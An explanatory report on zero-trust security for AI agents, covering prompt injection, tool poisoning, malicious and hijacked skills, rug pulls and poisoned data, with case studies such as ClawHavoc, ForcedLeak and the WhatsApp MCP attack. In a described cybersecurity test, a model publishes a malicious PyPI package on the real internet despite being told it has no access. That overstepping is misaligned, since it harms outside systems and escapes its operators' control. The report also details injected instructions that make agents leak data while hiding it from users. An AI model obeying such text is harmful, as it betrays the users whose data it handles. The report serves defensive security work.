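# Zero-trust input handling and supply-chain attacks on AI agents

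## What does zero trust mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results until it finishes the task or gives up. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. An agent's supply chain is everything it depends on that other people made and often still control: the model, the tools, the add-ons, and the documents and messages it reads. Someone who tampers with any part of that chain may be able to steer the agent, which acts with whatever access its owner has given it.

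Zero trust is a network security principle that requires every request for access to be checked when it is made. Neither the request's origin nor an earlier check is a reason to grant it. Network engineers developed the principle for employees and their computers, and security agencies and researchers now apply it to AI agents. Much of it carries over, but one part, related to how language models read text, does not.

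### How an agent works

One example is an invoice assistant in the accounts department of a small company. It reads emails from suppliers and the PDF invoices attached to them. It converts foreign amounts by calling a currency tool that another firm runs. It follows an installed skill for laying out payment records. It keeps notes in memory between sessions, such as which supplier bills quarterly, and it can send payments through the company's bank.

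The model only reads and writes text, so it cannot open an email or move money itself. A program around it fills the context window, which is all the text the model reads before its next step. The model then writes a request to call a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the window, and the model reads everything again. To process one invoice, the agent might fetch the email, open the PDF, convert the amount, look up the supplier in memory, format the record and pay. By the last step, the window holds the company's instructions, the supplier's email, the text of the PDF, the currency tool's description and answer, the skill and the memory notes in one continuous text.

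A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a bank transfer. Models usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of a travel assistant. The user types a request, the model works out what it needs, and a client library turns that into MCP messages. The server matches each message to a tool that looks up flights or visa rules, then returns the result. The server also supplies a written description of each tool so that the model can choose among them, and these descriptions go into the context window too. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly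 downloads of its main development kits.

The Agent Skills project defines a skill as a folder with one required file of written instructions and optional scripts and reference material. At start-up the agent loads only the skill's name and description. When a task matches, it reads the full instructions into its context window and follows them, running the scripts if needed. A skill's author therefore doesn't have to trick the model into following instructions, because the agent is meant to follow them. A plugin is a package that can combine skills, tools and settings, so installing one may add several of these at once.

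*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on running agents, divides attacks through data into those that target the context window and those that target long-term memory. Text that manipulates the context window usually loses its effect when the session resets, while a false entry in long-term memory can influence many later sessions.

Yang and colleagues also explain why an agent's supply chain is harder to inspect than ordinary software's. A conventional program declares its libraries before anyone runs it, so a developer can list them, verify their signatures and scan them for known flaws. An agent picks up some of its dependencies while it works. In their example, an agent booking a trip to Berlin finds a blog post about a hotel discount and downloads the code library the post recommends. Nobody could have reviewed that post when setting up the agent. The invoice assistant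 has both kinds of dependency, since the company knows about the currency tool and the skill in advance but not what tomorrow's emails will contain.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

An AI assistant should treat some of the text in its context window as instructions and the rest only as information. Older software had the same problem, which programmers have largely solved. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a poorly written program passes them to the database to be run. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's text as a value that the database never interprets as a command.

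Language models have no such slot, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and that operation does not separate instructions from the material they apply to. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content the agent reads as if its user had given them. A sentence hidden in an email or a PDF could similarly lead the invoice assistant to make a payment.

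Developers use tags to mark which text in the context window came from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to rank these sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how closely models' internal representations follow these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user's but was tagged as tool output. In three of the models, the wording outweighed the tag, and the classifier put the probability that this was user text at between 79% and 88%.

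Attacks succeeded more often when this misreading was stronger. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. In a separate experiment, the team reworded injected text to keep its argument but remove its imitated style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is fairly good evidence that style is a cause, which the correlation alone would not show.

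One possible defense is to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation and gives a way to estimate it without access to a model's internals. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's architecture to strengthen the separation. The researchers test it on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, inserting an unrelated instruction either where instructions belong or where data belongs. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second. This is a sensible measure for ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would handle an attacker, who can try many wordings and keep the one that works.

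David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, and proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view, the designer of a system that uses a language model has to assume the model will sometimes be confused and limit the consequences.

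### From the network perimeter to the single request

Network security went through a similar change. Companies used to put a firewall around their network and trust everything inside it. By 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, was arguing against relying on the firewall alone. John Kindervag (2010) then named the alternative zero trust in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester. The title refers to an old industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre.

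Kindervag objected that attackers get through the network perimeter or start out inside it. The report cites Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a firm that supplied software to the American credit bureaus, who had the passwords of the firm's clients and sold access to credit reports. The thefts continued for two years after Cummings left the job and involved about 30,000 identities. The weak point was a supplier, so the case is also part of the history of supply-chain attacks. Kindervag proposed treating all traffic as untrusted wherever it comes from, giving each user the minimum access, strictly enforced, and inspecting and logging everything. The report also makes an argument that still holds: a packet of data contains only a claim about who sent it, and no evidence of the sender's intent.

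Google rebuilt its own systems on similar lines. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that once an attacker breaches the perimeter, the privileged internal network is relatively easy to reach. Google removed the need for such a network and moved its company applications to the internet, where access depended on the device, its condition and its user.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, August 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, is the standard reference on zero trust. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request, with the least privilege necessary, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

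Two components carry out these decisions. The policy decision point checks a request against the rules and against information such as the requester's identity, the state of the device, the time and past behaviour. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the request and lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues call the area beyond the enforcement point an implicit trust zone. They compare it to the gate area of an airport, where everyone has passed the security checkpoint and counts as trusted. Zero trust aims to make that zone as small as possible by moving the enforcement point closer to what it protects.

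Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which in shortened form are:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs protection, whatever network it crosses.
3. Access covers one resource, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy decides, and may take behaviour and circumstances into account.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its equipment and software.
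6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and re-evaluation continues afterwards.
7. The organisation collects information about all of this and uses it to improve its security.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the tenets of zero trust to AI agents. Tools, memories and connections to the model count as resources. Channels between agent and tool need authentication, and messages need provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who made them and how. The policy depends on where an instruction came from, the value at stake and whether the action can be undone. Permission is re-evaluated at every tool call, and the company can revoke it mid-task.

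The last requirement is stricter than the third tenet, which allows a requester to have been evaluated "sometime recently". That is reasonable for an employee at a desk, but a single PDF read between two tool calls can change what an agent is trying to do.

In practice, an agent's enforcement point is a gateway between the agent and its tools. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a design for groups of agents that delegate work to one another, assumes that an agent cannot police its own tool calls. The enforcement point intercepts each call and executes it only if the decision point permits, so a refused call is blocked even when the model ignores every warning in its context window. The July 2026 version of MCP makes such gateways easier to build because each request is now independent of any session and names its method and tool in a header that a gateway can check. However, the header does not show whether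 a sentence in a PDF led the model to call the payment tool.

### From access to data flows

That missing information is the part of zero trust that does not carry over. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents in supercomputing centres, describes a "hijacked authorized agent". Injected text has changed the agent's goal, but the agent still has valid credentials, has permission for the files it opens, and sends its encrypted traffic to an approved address. Every identity check correctly succeeds. *The Agent Identity Problem*, Valenzuela's article for the security training organisation SANS, makes the same point about companies, where the user, the device and the source of a request can all pass inspection even though someone has subverted the agent's purpose.

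A company applying zero trust to an agent therefore has to examine what flows into and out of the agent, as well as who is asking. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took this view in joint guidance of May 2026. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they ask for controls wherever information goes into or comes out of the system, which covers what users type, the agent's calls to its tools, the preparation of data and the running of the model.

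One of their scenarios, though invented, is close to the invoice assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Both are ordinary design decisions. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow and, through it, uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out these actions.

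For the invoice assistant, the points of entry and exit are these:

| Data flow | Direction | Who controls the content |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and requests from the accounts clerk | In | The company |
| Supplier emails | In | Anyone who can write to the invoice address |
| PDF invoices | In | The supplier, or whoever altered or forged the file |
| Description of the currency tool | In | The firm that runs the tool, or anyone who takes over its server |
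| Exchange rates from the tool | In | The same firm, and the source of its rates |
| Requests to the currency tool | Out | The model writes them; the firm that runs the tool can read and keep them |
| Instructions in the formatting skill | In | The skill's author, and anyone able to publish a new version |
| Scripts in the formatting skill | Run on the company's computer | The author, and the authors of any code the scripts download |
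| Notes saved to memory | Out, and back in later | The model, under the influence of everything in its context window at the time |
| The context window sent to the model, and the model's reply | Out and in | The company that provides the model |
| Payment orders | Out | The model writes them; the company sets the limits and the bank executes them |
| Confirmations from the bank | In | The bank |
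| Payment records for the clerk | Out | The model, following the skill |

The company fully controls only the flow in the first row. The assistant wrote the notes in the memory row itself, and they sit on the company's own disk, but they may still repeat a false statement from an email that arrived in March. Sorting the flows by location, with the memory and the skill as "internal" and the emails as "external", would recreate the soft centre that Kindervag complained about.

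The NSA warns that an MCP server can often change what it does or what data it reaches after a user has approved it, without asking for consent again. The company therefore continues to depend on the firm that runs the currency tool, and its review on the day of installation doesn't cover later changes.

The outgoing rows are easy to overlook. A request to convert 4,000 dollars into euros needs only an amount and two currency codes. If it also contains a supplier's bank details, the assistant is leaking them, whatever the reason.

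### Three questions inside "validation"

People use the word validation for checks on all of these flows, and it covers three questions that need different methods.

*Is this the component that the company approved?* Someone reviewed the formatting skill before installing it, so the company can compare today's copy with the reviewed one and get an exact answer. The answer is less exact for the currency tool, which runs on another firm's server, because the company can compare the tool's description with last week's but cannot see its code. The question hardly applies to supplier emails, since nobody approves an invoice before it arrives. The nearest equivalent is to verify who sent it.

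*Is its content harmless?* Answering this requires judging what the content means, and a person, a program or another model can mistake harmful content for harmless or the reverse. The question is also independent of the first. A skill may match the approved copy exactly and still contain a harmful instruction that the reviewer missed, while a copy that does not match may differ only by a harmless spelling correction.

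Under zero trust, a system decides whether a given piece of data may cause a given action. Suppose an email from a regular supplier announces a new bank account and contains no hidden command. If a thief sent it from the supplier's hijacked mailbox, it can read exactly like a genuine notice and pass the check on the sender, so inspecting the text can't show whether it is honest. The company can still rule that no email may change the destination of a payment until someone has telephoned the supplier. This rule limits what an email can cause, whether or not the email is honest. David C quotes, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, the general rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. To enforce this, a system needs a separate mechanism to track where each piece of data came from.

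The questions also separate the four conditions that Yang and colleagues set for using a tool safely. Two of them, that the tool is the one intended and that its code is intact, fall under the first question. A third, that the tool acts within bounded authority, falls under the last. The fourth, that the tool does what its description implies, takes a judgement about content.

Reducing the third question to a list of permitted actions makes enforcement simpler, but the list can't stop an attack that uses only those actions. The invoice assistant's list includes paying suppliers, because that is its job, so it would permit payment of a forged invoice for a normal amount. Li and colleagues built a system that derives from an agent's task which files, network addresses, tools and volumes of data the agent may use, and watches its operations for violations. In their tests, these constraints alone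 detected 75% of the attacks, and adding patterns of known attacks raised this to 100%. The tests covered four classes of attack that the team had implemented itself, so the results, especially the 100%, may not hold against new ones.

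## How do compromised tools and plugins get into an agent?

The invoice assistant's currency tool or formatting skill could be malicious when the company installs it, or turn malicious months later. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks through tools by when the tool becomes malicious and how the harm happens. In some attacks, the tool's own code does the damage, for example by copying a file to the attacker while converting a currency. In others, text from the tool, such as its description or results, leads the model to do the damage.

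The two distinctions give four kinds of attack. For the invoice assistant they might look like this:

| | Through the tool's own code | Through text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Present at installation | The skill's formatting script also sends saved passwords to its author | The currency tool's description contains an instruction to add supplier bank details to every request |
| Added by an update | A new version of the script starts sending passwords | The currency firm's server starts supplying a description with that instruction |

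Security researchers call an attack from the bottom row a rug pull, because the component turns malicious after someone has reviewed and installed it. A review before installation can catch only attacks from the top row. A filter on what the model reads cannot detect the malicious code in one column, because that code runs outside the context window. The malicious text in the other column has to pass through the context window and works only if the model follows it. Some agent programs ask the user to confirm each tool call, but Kan and colleagues point out that the user then approves the call without learning whether the code behind it has changed.

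Real attacks often combine malicious code with prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a study for the security company Snyk. All of them contained malicious code patterns, and 91% also contained prompt injection. According to the researchers, the injected text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject.

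### Malicious uploads

Some attackers publish a malicious component and wait for people to install it. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is the public registry where they find and download skills for it. According to The Hacker News (2026), anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

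The campaign's skills had names that people might search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 28 fake auto-updaters and 17 skills for Google's office software. Another 29 used variants of ClawHub's name to catch people who mistyped it, a trick known as typosquatting.

The documentation looked professional, but it listed a "prerequisite" to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs cannot open, containing a program that recorded keystrokes. On Macs, it was a script that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. In Kan and colleagues' classification, ClawHavoc is an attack that is present at installation and works through text, because the malware ran only if the user or the agent followed the instructions.

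The other six malicious skills Koi found were not part of the campaign. Two were working search tools for a prediction market, with a backdoor around line 180, among hundreds of ordinary lines. Running a search gave the attacker control of the computer. Koi thinks the author hid the backdoor there because reviewers tend to look at installation steps and obvious entry points. A third posed as a weather tool and sent the file containing the assistant's credentials to an outside address. All three attacked through their own code, so no one had to follow a suspicious instruction.

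By 16 February ClawHub had grown quickly to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Some of the new malicious skills claimed to scan other skills for malware.

### Lookalikes that turn malicious later

Anyone who inspects a malicious upload on the first day can catch it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign that avoided early detection on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel. On 2 July 2026 the attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with almost the same name. By 5 July skills.sh listed the copied skills and was counting their installs. The copies were still identical to the genuine skills, so even a thorough inspection would have found nothing malicious.

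The attacker added malicious code to the surrounding program on 6 July, then changed the skills themselves on 11 July by adding a new setup guide in seven places. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and included a command to download and run a program. That program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, access keys and other secrets. On 11 July, the leading skill was eighth on the registry's list of trending skills.

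The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. The malicious command was in a secondary document, which agents open only when they need it. Several skills also referred the agent to another skill, which then referred it to the guide. A reviewer who read only the main files would have found nothing wrong.

This campaign falls in the bottom row of the scheme and used both columns. The attacker used text in the setup guide and code in the changes to Paperclip's program. On 30 July the attacker added more code that ran automatically whenever someone installed the copy.

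The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Outside researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks after they turned malicious. Vercel and GitHub took them down within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them. This suggests people watch skill registries less closely than package registries. But some of the difference may be because the packages contained the stealing code itself, which existing malware detection is built to find, while the guide contained only an instruction to fetch it.

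By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. Zenity Labs stresses that each install does not represent a separate user, and it does not know how many people the campaign affected. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts. Zenity sells agent security, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* mentions, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. The quick removals by two other companies support its account of the attack, but they do not show how many people were affected.

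### Names that pass to someone else

Checking for lookalike names doesn't help when the name is correct but its owner has changed. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two large skill registries that mainly index public GitHub repositories, where developers publish code. Such a listing links to an address, and an agent that downloads the skill gets whatever is at that address at the time.

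A repository's address includes the developer's account name. When developers rename their accounts, the old name becomes available to anyone. CraftedSignal (2026) explains that an attacker can register the old name and create a repository with the same name as the original, so that all later downloads come from the attacker's repository. The study it summarises found 121 skills that depended on seven such repositories. The most popular had more than 2,000 downloads.

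The security company AIR calls takeovers of this kind SkillJacking. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that AIR found 925 skills in active use that someone had hijacked from their original maintainers, and that these skills reached 134,000 agents. The article describes the research as a demonstration and doesn't identify who carried out the takeovers. The figures are therefore better evidence of how many agents depend on names that someone else can take over than of how many agents criminals have compromised. AIR also found a way around version pinning, which is supposed to keep a plugin at one reviewed version.

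The scheme classifies a takeover as an update because the skill was benign when users installed it. The new owner can change its scripts, instructions or both.

A name may also be free because nobody has ever used it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a test in which an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, had to break into a fictional company's systems. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Among the company's documents, the model found setup instructions naming a Python package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI.

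The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a malware scanner at a security company, which automatically installed new packages to check them. The model obtained the company's credentials this way and used them to get further into its systems. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, which is the kind of trust based on origin that zero trust rejects.

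In July Anthropic said the model had believed everything was part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after closer analysis, and now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs of the real internet, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's beliefs make little difference to anyone who installs packages. The package was malicious from the start and acted through its own code, and the 15 systems had no more protection against it than against a human attacker's package.

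### Ordinary updates

A component's own developer can also turn it malicious. An unofficial package called postmark-mcp, distributed through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, let agents send email through the Postmark service. The first 15 versions worked as promised, but in September 2025 version 1.0.16 added a line that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email.

The update acted through code, and the agent had no way to notice it. The emails still reached their recipients, and the tool still reported success. If the invoice assistant had used postmark-mcp to answer suppliers, the developer would have received any payment details in those emails.

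Attackers used updates to trusted software to deliver malicious code long before there were agents. Kan and colleagues cite event-stream, a popular npm package whose new maintainer added code to steal cryptocurrency, and XZ Utils, a compression library for Linux whose maintainer spent about two years building trust before adding a backdoor. Agents that use such packages face the same risk, and permissions can make it worse. In seven agent programs that Kan and colleagues tested, a tool could keep the permissions a user had granted it after its code changed.

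### Descriptions that misuse another tool

The tool descriptions from all of an agent's MCP servers share one context window, so text from one server can affect how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that place malicious instructions in a tool's description. The term now also covers malicious instructions in a tool's results.

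Willison explains the basic form of the attack with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also accepts a text input called "sidenote". The tool's description contains instructions for the model to read a private file, put its contents in the sidenote and avoid mentioning this to the user. The tool then passes the file's contents to the attacker and returns the correct sum, so a user who looked only at the answer would see nothing unusual.

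A few days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a version of this attack that misuses a legitimate tool. The researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server, which could read and send the user's messages, and to a malicious server that offered an unrelated, harmless-looking tool. After the user approved that tool, the malicious server replaced its description with one containing instructions about WhatsApp, a change known as a rug pull. The agent followed the instructions and sent the user's message history to the attacker.

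Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* points out that the stolen messages left through WhatsApp itself, so a network monitor would not have detected a connection to a strange address. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because the agent had legitimate access to the messages in readable form. The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp, so it used the agent as a confused deputy. The agent didn't have to call the server's tool, since reading the tool's new description was enough to trigger the attack.

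This limits what a company can learn by reviewing tools one at a time. The invoice assistant's currency tool can only look up exchange rates, but its description could still influence which account number the model writes into a payment order. Researchers tested the WhatsApp attack on their own set-up, so the result is evidence that the attack can work but doesn't measure how often criminals use it.

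### Why an agent chooses the malicious tool

A model usually has to call a malicious tool before the tool can do harm, and it chooses tools mainly by their names and descriptions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, tested how far an attacker can exploit this. They had a language model write tool descriptions in five persuasive styles, claiming authority, urgency, completeness, low cost or better security. They then ran an agent three times with each description and discarded those that never led it to choose the tool. In a second stage, they refined the text that the tool returned, using records of failed runs to work out why the agent had not followed the instructions in it.

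The test environment had 95 everyday tasks and 527 legitimate tools on 70 servers. With GLM-4.6, the model used to tune the malicious tools, the agent called the malicious tool in 93.6% of runs. Four other models called the same tools in 63.6% of runs on average, without further tuning. The full attack, in which the agent also leaked data, made unauthorised changes or abandoned its proper reasoning, succeeded in 74.4% of runs on GLM-4.6 and 24.5% on the others.

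Attacks that get a model to choose a tool therefore seem to transfer to new models more easily than attacks that get it to obey the tool's output. This is somewhat reassuring if the attack depends on text, but less so if the tool runs malicious code on the user's computer, because a single call is enough. In the scheme, A2M's tools are malicious at installation and act through text, but the same persuasive descriptions could be used in any of the four kinds of attack.

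The percentages probably overstate what a real attacker would achieve. The model that wrote the descriptions knew the user's task, which an attacker would have to guess. Another language model judged whether the full attacks succeeded, and it may have made mistakes.

Attackers can persuade an agent even earlier, when it searches for something to install. In July 2026 the security company Island reported about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from an operation it calls FakeGit. More than 800 of them were disguised as skills or MCP servers. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that when Island's researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, both recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice.

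An agent can find a malicious repository without anyone sending it a link. When asked for a skill that writes cinematic prompts, Claude Code found a genuine repository and a malicious one. It recommended the genuine one, but in the same answer it gave the malicious one's installation steps, which included clicking past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it examined the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it. Help Net Security gives no success rate, so these examples don't show how often agents make this mistake. More than 600 listings for FakeGit's repositories had also appeared in public AI registries, and some registries copied the attackers' documentation, including the malicious download link, onto their own pages.

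### How common are malicious skills?

The published counts range from under 0.2% to about 17% of skills. Koi and Snyk examined ClawHub in early February 2026. Liu and colleagues covered nearly 100,000 skills from two other registries, and *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered about 150,000 skills from seven registries.

| Study | Sample | What counts as malicious | Confirmation | Result |
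|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | No formal definition; the cases include malware, backdoors and theft of credentials | A researcher validated every finding | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills that ClawHub had ever hosted | Harmful payloads such as malware, backdoors and data theft | Researchers checked flagged skills by hand, but not all of them | 76 (1.9%) |
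| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | At least one of six harmful behaviours, with signs of intent | Test runs, then review by two researchers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills from seven registries, without duplicates | Sensitive operations that combine into a harmful sequence | Researchers reviewed 620 flagged skills by hand | 400 (0.27%) |

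Liu and colleagues applied the strictest test. Their six behaviours are stealing credentials, sending out private data, running code from elsewhere, abusing privileges, manipulating the agent and hiding undocumented functions. The code also had to suggest intentional abuse, which excludes bugs. They first searched every skill for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They ran these in isolated environments with fake passwords and keys as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two of the researchers independently reviewed those and confirmed 157. The registries removed all 157.

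Wang and colleagues looked for harmful behavior spread across several files. In their example, a skill's instructions call for a diagnostic report, its settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the report, and a script uploads it. Each step could belong to a legitimate troubleshooting tool. Their program links such steps and flags suspicious combinations for human review. When they published, the registries had not yet confirmed the 400 cases.

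One campaign, ClawHavoc, explains most of the gap between Koi's figure and those of the two large studies. Without the campaign's 335 skills, Koi's count would be 6 out of 2,522, or about 0.24%, which is between Liu's and Wang's results. The close match may be partly luck, since six is a small number, but it suggests that ClawHub was unusual mainly because someone was flooding it at the time. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, before Koi reported the campaign, and from registries that the campaign may not have reached.

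Copied skills also make the counts harder to compare. Many ClawHavoc skills had the same name with a different random ending, and Koi counted each one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted it again if someone republished it under another name or author. In Liu and colleagues' sample, one actor produced 54.1% of the malicious skills. Counting attackers instead of skills would give much smaller numbers in all these studies, and probably more similar ones.

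The methods also miss different things. Liu and colleagues ran skills on Linux for at most 60 seconds. Skills like those in ClawHavoc, which require someone to download a Windows or Mac program first, might do nothing visible in such a test. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that passed the first search, so their count of 157 is best read as a minimum. Snyk's count of 76 is also best read as a minimum, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. The incomplete review could explain much of the difference between Snyk's count and Koi's on the same marketplace.

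Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scanner flagged at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of ClawHub's skills, but they had confirmed far fewer as malicious. They also distinguish malicious skills from vulnerable ones, such as a skill written in good faith that handles passwords carelessly and could help someone else's attack.

Two other counts fit the same pattern. According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. Another company, ESET, later scanned nearly 900,000 skills and found more than 3,000 malicious ones, according to the website Live in the Future. That is about 0.3%, close to the rates in the other large samples.

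None of these percentages is the company's probability of installing a malicious formatting skill, because people don't pick skills at random and attackers imitate the skills people want. In February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, yet by July the Paperclip copies were trending on the same registry. Anyone counting malicious skills on 5 July would have classed those copies as harmless.

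## How can poisoned data steer an agent?

An attacker can steer an agent by changing only what it reads, without tampering with any tool, skill or package. Even if the invoice assistant's currency tool and formatting skill contain no malicious code or instructions, a supplier's email can change which account receives a payment, because the model's next step depends on the text in its context window.

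An agent therefore depends on its data sources as a program depends on its code libraries, and anyone who can alter a source can change what the agent does without touching the agent itself. An agent that sets up software by following its documentation, for example, depends on whoever wrote the documentation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes researchers who traced installations of unknown or untrusted code to coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. One of them, Alon Hertz, said that "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them", and that the people supervising the agents don't either. *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports tests in which researchers hid instructions in README files, the guides that come with most software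 projects. Agents sent sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases.

Data is harder to check than a software library because a new invoice, for example, has no approved version to compare it with. Poisoned data can steer an agent with an instruction, as in an indirect prompt injection, or with just a false statement, such as a wrong account number. In the second case, the agent does its job correctly but with bad information.

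The damage from poisoned data depends partly on how long its influence lasts. The data may affect a single task, every later session, or everything the model does for as long as anyone uses it.

### Poison that lasts for one task

Companies keep customer records in Salesforce's software, and its Agentforce agents work on those records. Many companies put a form for potential customers on their website, and each submission becomes a record. The security company Noma found that a stranger could write instructions into this form. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the record, the agent followed the instructions, looked up sensitive customer data and sent it out inside the web address of an image. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10.

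Salesforce had a list of domains its pages could connect to, and the image address was on one of them. That domain's registration had expired, so an attacker could take it over. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. This fix limits where agents can send data but doesn't make the model better at recognising planted instructions. It also works only while Salesforce keeps track of who owns each domain on the list.

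In DockerDash, another of Noma's findings, the instructions were in a label. Docker packages software into "images", which carry descriptive labels that normally do nothing. When a developer asked Docker's AI assistant, Gordon, about a poisoned image, Gordon read the label and passed the instruction to the gateway that connects it to its tools. The gateway then ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. Docker released a fix in November 2025.

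Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes an attack called ContextCrush. A developer asks the coding program Cursor for help, and the agent fetches documentation from a poisoned library on Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents. Hidden instructions tell the agent to read local files and copy their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls, while the developer sees only ordinary help with code.

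The harm in ForcedLeak and ContextCrush required an agent that could read text from strangers, access private data and send information out. Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills, and half of the servers that could communicate externally had all three abilities in the same set of tools. The poisoned text leaves the agent's context when the session ends, but it remains in the customer record or documentation page and can affect the next agent that reads it.

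### An instruction file that changes the agent's settings

Coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where they start. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to explain how a project works, so agents are meant to follow them. In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without the user clicking anything or giving permission.

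Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes how software from the company Forever blocked a coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. Researchers traced the instruction to a text file in the Downloads folder, but nobody knew how the file had got there. It looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines, which seems to have helped the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program but have no such rule for plain text.

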